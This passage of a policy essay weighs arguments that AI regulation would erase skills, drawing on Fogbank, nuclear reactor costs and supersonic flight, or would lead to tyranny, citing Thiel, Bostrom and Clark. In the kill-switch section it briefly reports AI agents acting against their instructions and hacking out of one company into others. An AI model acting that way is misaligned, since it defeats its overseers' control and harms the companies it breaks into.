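The United States once lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 nuclear warhead, which is carried on submarines. Officials had closed the plant that made it, and many of the experienced staff had retired. When the government wanted to refurbish the warheads, the responsible agency had few records of the process, according to GAO (2009), the audit office of Congress. The agency eventually solved the problem, and said that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than" the original, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

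The country also lost the ability to make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped production in 1989. GAO's *NNSA Needs to Establish a Cost and Schedule Baseline* (2008) reports that in 1996 the government told the Los Alamos laboratory to re-establish production. Los Alamos delivered its first pit for the stockpile in 2007. Opponents of regulation could fairly cite this case, because federal agents had raided Rocky Flats over environmental crimes a few months before it stopped work. But the Cold War was also ending, so the government was in no hurry to replace the plant.

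A gap in orders can also destroy a capability, without any new rule. Scott, in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*, reports that British shipbuilders lost knowledge and skills they needed for the Astute class of nuclear submarines, which raised costs and delayed the boats. Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Learning from Experience*, traced the problem to a long gap between submarine programmes. When the US Navy faced a similar gap, RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* recommended starting the next class early and designing it slowly, or paying to keep more designers than the current work required.

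Better records would have helped with Fogbank, but some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to write down. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb designers depend on it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if it had the old documents.

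Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on three kinds of evidence, which they also set out in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. One is the history of Los Alamos. Physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb by early 1943, and the laboratory's first plan called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work involved practical problems, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

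They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy a test explosion released. They relied on experience to judge what the programs left out.

The last kind of evidence comes from other countries' attempts to build the bomb. Soviet and British scientists began by trying to reproduce an American design and still had to work much of it out again. Iraq bought equipment abroad and produced at least five designs, but it lacked skilled staff and had no bomb by 1991. The shortage of skills was only part of the reason, because an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor.

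This shows that bomb-making skills are hard to acquire. It is less direct evidence about losing them, because no country has stopped designing bombs for two generations and then tried again. MacKenzie and Spinardi also gave three reasons why relearning might be easier than learning. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible, they could borrow skills from related industries such as nuclear power, and they might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

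### Why AI figures cite nuclear power

In 2024 Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote a retrospective on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. He called policy "a ratchet" and said he was increasingly at odds with proposals such as licences for AI developers. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and "its apparent chilling effect on reactor construction in the USA" as "a cautionary lesson".

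Marc Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power". He called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Peter Thiel had argued in a 2015 newspaper essay, *The New Atomic Age We Need*, that government policy had stopped reactor technology from advancing.

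Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In May 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models, and he and two colleagues suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. He knew the NRC's caution first-hand, because he chaired the reactor company Oklo when the NRC rejected its licence application in 2022.

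Clark's word "apparent" makes his claim easy to defend. He didn't say that the NRC was the only cause, or that Americans had forgotten how to build reactors. An argument that AI regulation would destroy a capability depends on both of those stronger claims, or something close to them.

### What made reactors expensive

American reactors became much more expensive to build. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the industry doubled the total capacity it had built. Costs usually fall as builders gain experience, but here they rose even within each of the four most common designs. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

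Costs began to climb before the NRC opened in 1975. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that they fell at first and then turned sharply upward in the late 1960s and 1970s. Regulation may still have contributed, because the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had already been tightening its rules, but the NRC is unlikely to be the sole cause.

Utilities had made 40% of their cancellations of nuclear plants before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, according to *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016). The regulations that followed the accident, which many people blame for the cancellations, therefore can't explain all of them. Demand for electricity had grown much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities no longer needed all the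 plants they had ordered. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, partly through new safety requirements.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that, for one common design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The government database behind these figures lists interrelated causes, including new safety rules, owners' hurried reactions to them, work that crews had to redo, and low morale, but gives no breakdown of how much each contributed.

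The researchers then tried to separate the causes for one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interrupting work on site, another 30% to research and design changes, and the remaining 40% or so to workers becoming less productive for other reasons.

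The 30% applies only to the building, whose direct costs were just 3% to 4% of the plant's total. It also understates regulation's effect on the building. For instance, stricter quality rules slowed construction, but the researchers counted part of that slowdown under research and design rather than regulation. Designers also made the steel shell five times thicker, partly for safety, to suit a new cooling system that needs less action from operators in an emergency. Nobody can say exactly how much of that decision was due to regulators.

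Bad management wasted a lot of labour. In a survey of six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, or because several crews were trying to work in the same space. But the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. The timing suggests regulation made the waste worse.

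Interest is another large cost, because a utility borrows for years before it can sell any electricity. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant, spread evenly over the construction period, and pays interest on the growing debt until the plant opens. The total cost depends on both the delay and the interest rate:

| Construction time | 5% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.16 billion | $1.43 billion |
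| 12 years | $1.36 billion | $2.13 billion |

A utility that plans to build a plant in six years at 5% interest, but takes twelve years at 12%, pays an extra $0.97 billion. The delay alone would have added $0.20 billion, and the higher rate alone $0.27 billion. The other $0.50 billion arises only because the two happened together. American builders had both problems around 1980, so a critic of the regulators and a critic of the central bank could each blame their target for that $0.50 billion. There is therefore no single true percentage for regulation's share of the cost of those plants.

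### South Korea and Georgia

Other countries provide a rough comparison. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which covered 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in many of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea first imported large foreign reactors and later developed its own design, and a single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants.

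Koomey and colleagues objected that the study left out interest, which hides the cost of delays. They also pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the utility itself and that no independent auditor had checked them. Outside South Korea, costs in the study's own data rose almost everywhere from the 1970s. These objections are serious. Some of the South Korean savings may also have come from poor checking, since investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

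The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, also reports that builders finished the second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida in six years at a fairly competitive cost, even though the Three Mile Island accident happened during construction. Other American plants of the time took far longer under the same regulator, so utilities and their contractors must account for much of the variation in construction time.

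When Americans started building nuclear reactors again after a gap of about thirty years, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia planned to add two for $14 billion. By 2020 the estimate was $25 billion, as Eash-Gates and colleagues reported, and the final cost was about $35 billion. The second new reactor began commercial operation in 2024. At Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, perhaps partly because they lacked skills and training. The South Carolina project's owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

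By the definition above, Americans had lost part of the capability. They could still run reactors, which supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2019, but they had to relearn how to build them. Another part had relocated, since a South Korean company made Vogtle's reactor vessels. The loss wasn't permanent, because both reactors now work, but relearning was very expensive.

### Faster licences since 2024

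American politicians have since acted on the belief that licensing is a large part of the problem. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up reviews, and on 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and meet deadlines. In September 2026, the NRC (2026) approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after a 14-month review. On 9 November it approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors beside a Dow chemical plant in Texas, its third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year. The NRC kept to an 18-month schedule for that review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

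The NRC has also changed its procedures. On 30 October it finalised a rule meant to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reported. In November it told its committee of independent safety experts to focus on new designs and other important safety questions. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a much larger change, a 553-page proposal that would combine decades of planned reforms in a single rule.

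These reforms have shortened the wait for permission to build, but they haven't yet shown that Americans can build reactors cheaply. The owners of the Texas plant still need a separate licence before they can load fuel. If licensing was the main obstacle, the plants approved in 2026 should cost roughly what their owners expect. If they go over budget as badly as Vogtle did, even after quick reviews, poor management and lost skills will look like the larger problem. A fair judgement would also count any accidents that a slower review might have prevented.

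### Supersonic airliners

Supersonic passenger flight is a clearer example of a lost capability, but there is less reason to think regulation caused the loss. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973 because of sonic booms. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and before the ban Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde, which used far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet.

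British Airways and Air France flew Concorde across the Atlantic, where the ban didn't apply, until 2003. They retired it after a fatal crash in 2000, a slump in air travel and a decision by Airbus to stop supporting the ageing aircraft. The ban therefore didn't end Concorde's service, but it may have prevented a successor, because an airliner that can't fly at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles has a much smaller market.

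On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land and set a noise standard instead. Five months earlier, the American start-up Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound, so engineers still understood the aerodynamics, which air forces had used all along. An engine for an airliner is harder to find. Rolls-Royce left Boom's project in 2022 and Boom began developing its own engine, but replacing a supplier takes years, much longer than lifting a ban.

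### From reactors to AI

To conclude from nuclear power that regulation would destroy an AI capability, someone has to accept five premises:

1. Safety regulation made American reactors much more expensive.
2. Utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly for that reason.
3. Once the orders stopped, Americans forgot how to build reactors.
4. An AI law would stop AI development as completely as the orders for reactors stopped.
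5. AI developers would then forget their skills too.

The evidence supports the claim about cost, although nobody knows how much regulation contributed. It also largely supports the claim about forgetting, as Vogtle's concrete shows. The claim about why the orders stopped is doubtful, because demand for electricity was weak and utilities were cancelling plants before Three Mile Island. Even if all the history is right, the argument still depends on the two claims about AI, which are its weakest part.

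Most AI laws so far don't stop developers from working. A developer that publishes a safety plan under California's SB 53 can keep gaining practice by training models. A licensing law could delay releases, but not the work inside the laboratories. The closest equivalent to the gap in reactor orders would be a long ban on training large models, and a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

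Most of what developers know would also be hard to lose. Thousands of people have copies of the published papers that describe the basic methods, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Copies of open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro will keep working whatever legislators do.

However, a downloaded model gives its owner little idea of how to train a better one. American officials similarly still had warheads containing Fogbank when they could no longer produce it. Training a better model takes skills that people learn on the job, such as choosing the training data and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks. When Meta's engineers trained a large language model called OPT, they had to restart the training run manually at least 35 times in about two months because of hardware failures, according to the logbook Meta published. Engineers can write down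 much of this experience, but a laboratory that trains the most capable models has commercial reasons to keep its notes secret.

All three reasons MacKenzie and Spinardi gave for expecting quicker relearning apply to AI. Everyone knows that capable models are possible. Engineers can practise related skills at cloud computing companies or on smaller models, and chips may improve enough during a pause to make an easier route affordable. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a gap of about two generations, long enough for every experienced designer to retire. After a pause of two or three years, most AI engineers would still be available, even if they had fallen behind colleagues abroad.

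Chipmaking is easier to lose, because it depends on a few suppliers and on skills that take years to learn. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But AI safety laws don't regulate those machines, and chipmakers also sell to phone and computer companies, which would keep buying even if AI developers stopped.

A more modest version of the prediction, such as LeCun's warning about academic research, is believable. If university researchers had no large models to study for ten years, few professors would have the experience to train students, and universities would have to relearn the work from companies. A country with much stricter rules than its rivals could also lose its best engineers to them. The capability would still exist abroad, but regaining it might be slow, as it has been for American makers of reactor parts.

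### Signs of a loss

Anyone who predicts that an AI law will destroy a capability should expect to see some of these signs:

- Developers take longer, or spend more, to train a model as good as one they made before, although chips are no dearer.
- A team with complete documentation of an older model tries to reproduce it and fails.
- People with experience of training the largest models leave the field faster than newcomers learn from them.
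- The only supplier of an essential part or service closes, and nobody replaces it.
- Developers have to hire foreign companies for work they once did themselves, as Britain did when it brought in American submarine builders to help with the Astute class.
- Legislators repeal the law, money and customers return, and developers still can't do what they did before.

All of these except the last could begin years before a capability disappears, early enough for legislators to change the law or pay to keep a team together. But a fall in investment could break up the same teams even without regulation.

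## The prediction that regulation leads to tyranny

If a law causes people to lose a skill, they can relearn it after legislators repeal the law. People who predict tyranny doubt that legislators would ever repeal it, because they expect governments to keep any power they receive. The investor Peter Thiel fears that attempts to control AI could help create a worldwide dictatorship. In 2024, Jack Clark of Anthropic made the much more modest claim that governments' powers build up over time and seldom shrink.

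### Thiel's route to a world state

Thiel puts his prediction in biblical terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel gave four lectures about him in San Francisco in September 2025 and took the series to Rome in March 2026. Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). Readers who don't share his religion can still assess the argument, because he thinks the Antichrist could be a political system as well as a person, and most of the steps leading to it are political.

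He explained those steps most clearly in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He said that in two stories about the Antichrist from the early 1900s, a charming leader takes over the world, but neither author explains convincingly how. Thiel suggested that a real tyrant would use fear. Since 1945 people have had weapons that could end civilisation, and now they also worry about engineered diseases and AI. If they are frightened enough, he argued, they will want someone to control the dangerous technology.

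One country can't control AI alone, because scientists elsewhere could carry on, so control has to be worldwide. It also has to be extremely strict. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, Thiel said, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". A state able to do that would have no rivals, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. He compared it to "East Germany with no escape".

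Thiel claims that nobody would be able to check such a state's power while it lasted, but he doesn't claim that it would last forever. He said in the same interview that the world state "doesn't quite work" and that AI might run out of control anyway. He called the idea a "speculative thesis" and gave no probability.

Thiel's two essays on the subject, both written with Sam Wolfe, add little about regulation. *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025) finds a "global, technocratic empire" hidden in a 1626 novella by Francis Bacon. *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026) is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. It makes no argument about AI rules, although *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented it as an attack on technology regulators.

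Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes Thiel calling the AI safety campaigner Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who "argue for world government to stop science".

Thiel also described a shorter route to tyranny, without a world government. If people stop developing risky technologies, he told the Hoover Institution, the economy stops growing, citizens fight over what there is, and politics becomes "much more autocratic". Germans' turn to Hitler during the Depression is some support for this. But Americans and Britons kept their democracies through the same slump, and Japan has remained democratic through three decades of very slow growth.

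### What arms control required

Some people do want worldwide control of AI, for the reason Thiel gave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, as Clark reported in his newsletter. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In an interview with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem". Each laboratory might be willing to slow down if its rivals did, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

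Nuclear weapons gave governments an even better reason to accept worldwide control. An American film of 1946 presented the choice as "one world or none". The same year, the United States proposed an international authority that would run all dangerous atomic work, with no country able to veto punishment for violations, but the Soviet Union refused. No world government formed over the next eighty years, and there was no nuclear war.

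The world controls nuclear weapons through a much weaker system than a world state. Most countries without them promised not to build them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check these countries' nuclear material, but the agency has no army and can only report violations. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. That is partly because bombs are expensive and many countries relied on American protection. The treaty also failed to stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, partial control seems to have helped.

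The treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. So Thiel is right that weak control can fail against a determined government. But his argument also requires frightened governments to choose strict control, and in this case they didn't. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, years after the Soviet programme became public.

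AI could be harder to control than uranium, because people can copy software in seconds. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could monitor large data centres without recording anyone's keystrokes.

Thiel's third lecture contains an example of this kind of control. According to Reason, he complained that Americans can hardly hide money anywhere because of tax treaties, the US Treasury's powers and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The United States gained much of that reach without conquest, because banks everywhere need access to dollars. A government that controlled the supply of chips might similarly restrict AI abroad without overwhelming force. Thiel's worry would remain because people would find such a system hard to escape, but the system would be far from total surveillance.

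International rules are also easier to leave than Thiel suggests. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* that countries carry out the Paris climate agreement through their own legislatures and courts, and that voters can remove the governments responsible. The United States has left that agreement twice.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom accepts several of Thiel's premises. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

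Atomic bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If just one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them.

Bostrom hypothesized that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have many different motives, a few of them murderous. He argued that protecting such a world would take far more effective policing and global governance, and described a surveillance system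 in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones.

Bostrom's claim was conditional, though Thiel treated it as a recommendation. Bostrom said only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also recognised that the surveillance could make tyranny more likely. The two men agree that worldwide control could be both effective and dangerous, but differ about which danger is greater.

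The disagreement depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad tyranny would be compared with devastation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of devastation this century is 10%, and worldwide control would cut it to 2% but create a 5% chance of lasting tyranny. Control then lowers the risk of devastation by eight percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by five, so it is worth having unless tyranny would be more than 1.6 times as bad as devastation. If the chance of tyranny is 12% instead, control is worth having only if tyranny would be less than two-thirds as bad as devastation.

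Thiel says he worries more about tyranny because "no one's worried about it". That may be a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

### The ratchet

In a passage quoted by Willison, Clark argued in 2024 that governments are reluctant to give power back, so the powers they receive today are "the floor of their power in the future". This argument doesn't depend on a world state or an apocalypse. Clark added, "I guarantee we will not be able to take it back." A guarantee amounts to a probability of 1, so one counterexample would refute it, though a weaker version of the claim could still be right.

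*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economist Robert Higgs, makes the best-known case for that weaker version. Higgs argued that the American government expanded during each great crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but not to its previous size. After the First World War, for example, the government returned the railways to their owners but kept the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. President Roosevelt used that act in peacetime, in 1933, to close the country's banks.

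Export controls have a similar history. In 1940 Congress gave the president broad power to stop exports, as a defence measure. Later Congresses renewed or replaced the law many times, and when it lapsed, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. In 2018 Congress made the authority permanent.

Higgs's account is hard to test because, like any claim about a law's effect, it depends on a comparison nobody can observe, in this case the twentieth century without its crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government came to spend a larger share of national income than America's did, so something other than war must have contributed to that growth. Sweden also remained a free country, so a ratchet doesn't necessarily lead to tyranny.

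The Civil Aeronautics Board is the clearest counterexample. From 1938 it decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge, and in forty years it let no new airline join the major carriers. Most of the big airlines wanted to keep it. But economists and politicians from both parties argued that it made flying expensive, and its chairman, Alfred Kahn, helped to dismantle it. Congress voted in 1978 to phase it out, and it closed at the end of 1984. Other departments took over a few of its duties, but the federal government no longer sets domestic air fares.

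Governments have also given up power over railway prices, and Colorado's legislators repealed their first AI law before it took effect. These examples refute Clark's guarantee. But the aviation board lasted for more than forty years, so repeal may come too late to help a company that needs a licence this year.

Estimating a base rate would require counting every regulatory power that Congress granted in some past decade, not just a few memorable cases. Security powers might well turn out to last longer than economic ones, because air passengers could see that they were paying too much, while citizens can seldom judge whether a secret threat has passed.

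### Clark's brake pedal

In early June 2026 Clark told BBC Newsnight that AI companies had an accelerator but no "brake pedal". He wanted people to be able to slow AI down through government policy, and he expected society to need new regulations (Islam and Hays, *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*). He didn't explain how such a policy would work.

In September, Clark said more specifically that lawmakers might have to decide whether companies must have a "kill switch" for their systems and whether a third party should be able to check it. Constantin (2026), in *AI kill switches may need to be mandatory*, reports that he pointed to events of that summer, when AI agents sometimes acted against their instructions and hacked out of one company and into others.

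His emphasis has clearly changed. In 2024 he disagreed with proposals for AI licences, new government bureaucracies and a temporary worldwide shutdown, but now he wants a way to slow the technology down. Someone must have the power to do that, and if it is a government, his own ratchet argument implies that the government will keep that power.

But the two positions are compatible. The ratchet is a drawback of giving governments power, and it can be worth accepting when the danger grows. In 2024 Clark objected that some proposals weren't "yet" backed by quantified risks and well-developed accounts of the threat. By 2026 he thought that behaviour researchers had previously seen only in simulations was appearing in real systems. A duty to have a working kill switch is also much narrower than a licensing system. Clark has written in his newsletter that he often expresses uncertainty about policy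 in public, and in *Import AI 410* he called policy based on fears of the world ending "very difficult".

He can't easily keep the guarantee in his prediction. If governments never return a power, he should want to know exactly who would control the brake before asking for one. He compared AI to the early oil industry, whose powerful owners eventually had to accept regulation. Oil is an awkward example for someone who believes governments never return a power, because the American government began controlling crude oil prices in 1971 and stopped in 1981.

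### Multiplying the steps

Thiel's argument depends on a series of steps, so one way to judge it is to estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. The figures below are made-up examples of what two imaginary readers might estimate for the period up to the end of the century.

| Step | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI creates a wide demand for strict control | 0.8 | 0.95 |
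| The major powers set up worldwide control | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| That control acquires force no country can resist | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Its holders become tyrants whom nobody can remove | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The believer is at most two and two-thirds times as confident as the sceptic about any one step, but about fifteen times as confident about the whole chain. Small errors compound in the same way. Someone who overestimates each of the four probabilities by 25% overestimates the result by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4.

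The method can also make a danger look too small. A critic can divide any story into more steps, and because few people like to assign probabilities as high as 0.99, the product falls each time. Ten steps at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Critics may also forget that the steps depend on one another. A world body with overwhelming force seems very unlikely today, but it would be much less surprising if fear had already led America and China to agree to joint control. Finally, the chain describes only one route to tyranny. A national government could use AI to become a tyranny without any world state, and that possibility needs its own estimate.

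A storyteller can mislead people in the other direction, by making a chain of events seem more likely than it is. Each step sounds plausible after the last, so listeners may judge the whole story by its typical step. If each of four steps has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, the probability of all four is only 0.41. A chain may also leave out a necessary step. Thiel's chain omits the claim that matters most to a legislator, which is that the bill in front of her makes worldwide control more likely.

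Suppose she thinks that a safety law like California's SB 53 would raise the chance of worldwide control from 0.30 to 0.31, and otherwise accepts the sceptic's figures. The chance of world tyranny then rises by about 0.1 percentage points. That increase would still be terrible if it were real. But the law might also prevent a serious accident, which Thiel and Higgs expect would make people demand drastic control. If the law lowered the chance of such a demand from 0.8 to 0.75, it would reduce the risk of tyranny overall. Anyone who believes that crises enlarge governments therefore has a reason to support modest rules that prevent crises.

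### What to check by 2031

A prediction about the end of the century can't be scored in time to help anyone, but some of the steps leading to the predicted outcome would be visible much sooner. The table lists events that could happen by 31 December 2031.

| Event | What it would support | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China let an international body inspect AI data centres without their consent to each visit | Thiel's prediction of worldwide control | Has not happened |
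| A democracy monitors private computers to find unauthorised AI | Thiel's prediction of total surveillance | No American law requires it |
| The US government blocks a model without publishing its reasons | Fears of arbitrary power | Critics say this happened in June 2026 |
| A court finds that officials used such a block to punish criticism or extract an unrelated concession | Fears that regulation becomes a tool of tyranny | Too early to tell |
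| Congress gives the government new AI powers with no expiry date and no right of appeal | The ratchet | Congress has passed no frontier AI law |
| Legislators repeal or narrow at least a quarter of the AI laws in force at the end of 2026 | The case against the ratchet | Colorado has already replaced one |

Inspections would show that one of the harder steps in Thiel's chain had become easier. They wouldn't themselves be tyranny, and most people might welcome them. If none of the first four events has happened by the end of 2031, people who expected a rapid slide into tyranny should consider it less likely than they did.

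### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who both favour light regulation, called this use of export controls "arbitrary" and "unexplained". R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that they disagreed with Anthropic's approach to regulation but said the government should not hang a "Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory. They also predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models" if such interventions continued. Researchers could test that by comparing how long companies wait to release finished models before and after June.

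The episode fits the fear of arbitrary power quite well. Officials blocked a company's main products at short notice, using a power Congress first granted in wartime. Anthropic had also been in a public dispute with the Defense Department, because it feared that the military would use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare. Without a full public explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the dispute caused the withdrawal.

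The withdrawal is much weaker evidence for Thiel's world state. One national government acted alone against a domestic company, using a tool designed to keep technology from foreigners. Governments might do this whether or not the world was heading for tyranny. Suppose this would happen in 30% of the futures that end in world tyranny and in 20% of the others. The sceptic's estimate should then rise from 2.9% to about 4.3%.

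The evidence is mixed for the ratchet, the idea that government influence grows and never shrinks. The government let the models return, but it kept the power to remove them. It also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and its voluntary testing framework is still secret. The government's influence over releases has therefore grown since May, but six months is far too short to show that it will never shrink.

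The absence of an AI law didn't protect Anthropic, because officials used an older, broader power. A statute could have limited them by requiring published reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal. Critics of regulation might reply that officials would then have had two powers to misuse instead of one. That worry is fair unless the statute also restricted the use of export controls. Legislators can also regulate the government itself, for example by banning the kind of surveillance that Anthropic feared. Thiel's argument doesn't account for such rules, which would make tyranny less likely.

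### The same fear about companies

Campaigners for regulation predict a different tyranny, in which a few companies gain power that voters can't take away. Olle's remark about the minivan was a mild version of this prediction. Clark once described the default outcome, alluding to a science-fiction novel, as a world that "a small number of companies rewire". Even Thiel said in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) that a few companies might capture much of the gain from AI.

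This prediction also requires a chain of events. A few companies have to control the best AI, and governments and other businesses have to become unable to do without it. Competitors and existing laws must then fail to restrain those companies, and the owners must use their position to escape elections and courts permanently. A sceptic might give these steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to 2.4%. That is close to the 2.9% for Thiel's chain, but both results are guesses, so the difference between them is meaningless. The multiplication has the same faults as before, because the steps depend on one another and a campaigner can make each one sound natural.

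The closest historical case is the East India Company. It began collecting taxes in Bengal in 1765, built an army larger than Britain's own and ruled much of India until the Crown took over in 1858, after a rebellion. So a company can become a tyrant and remain one for generations. But the English Crown had given the company a monopoly on trade with Asia, so its power didn't come simply from a lack of rules. An AI licence that only the largest laboratories could afford might also concentrate power, as the American Enterprise Institute warned.

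Standard Oil is a more hopeful case. It refined about 90% of America's oil in the 1880s. Competitors had reduced its share to less than two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court broke it up under a law Congress had passed in 1890. Existing law and competition both worked, though slowly. But oil companies never acquired a technology that could do their regulators' work.

Some signs of private domination could also appear by the end of 2031. The best models that anyone can download might fall more than two years behind the best closed ones, compared with about three months in December 2026. A major government might admit that it couldn't replace its AI supplier, or a company might defy a final court order without penalty.

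The June withdrawal counts against this prediction. Private investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion, according to Islam and Hays, and it still had to take its best models off the market when the Commerce Department acted. Companies may have more power over what goes into a law than over the officials who enforce it. But Congress hasn't passed the federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted, and lobbyists in most industries also offer legislators drafts.

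## How far to discount the person making the prediction

A legislator who knows that Anthropic drafted a bill has good reason to wonder whom the bill would help. She may discount what people tell her because they gain if she believes them, because they don't know the subject, or because their earlier predictions failed. These are all reasons to trust a person's word less, but none shows that the person is wrong. The baker who opposed closing the high street had money at stake, but she also knew better than anyone how many of her customers came by car.

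### What a lobbyist's warning is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 bills like the one the legislator is considering would drive companies away. A lobbyist warns her that this bill will do so. His employers want it stopped, so he would give the warning nine times in ten if it were true and eight times in ten if it were false. He would therefore warn about 18 of the 20 harmful bills and 64 of the 80 harmless ones. Of those 82 bills, 18 are harmful, so his warning raises her estimate from 20% to about 22%.

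The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would make a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the starting odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, by this ratio gives odds of 0.281, which is the same 22% probability as before. If the ratio were 1, the warning would not change her estimate.

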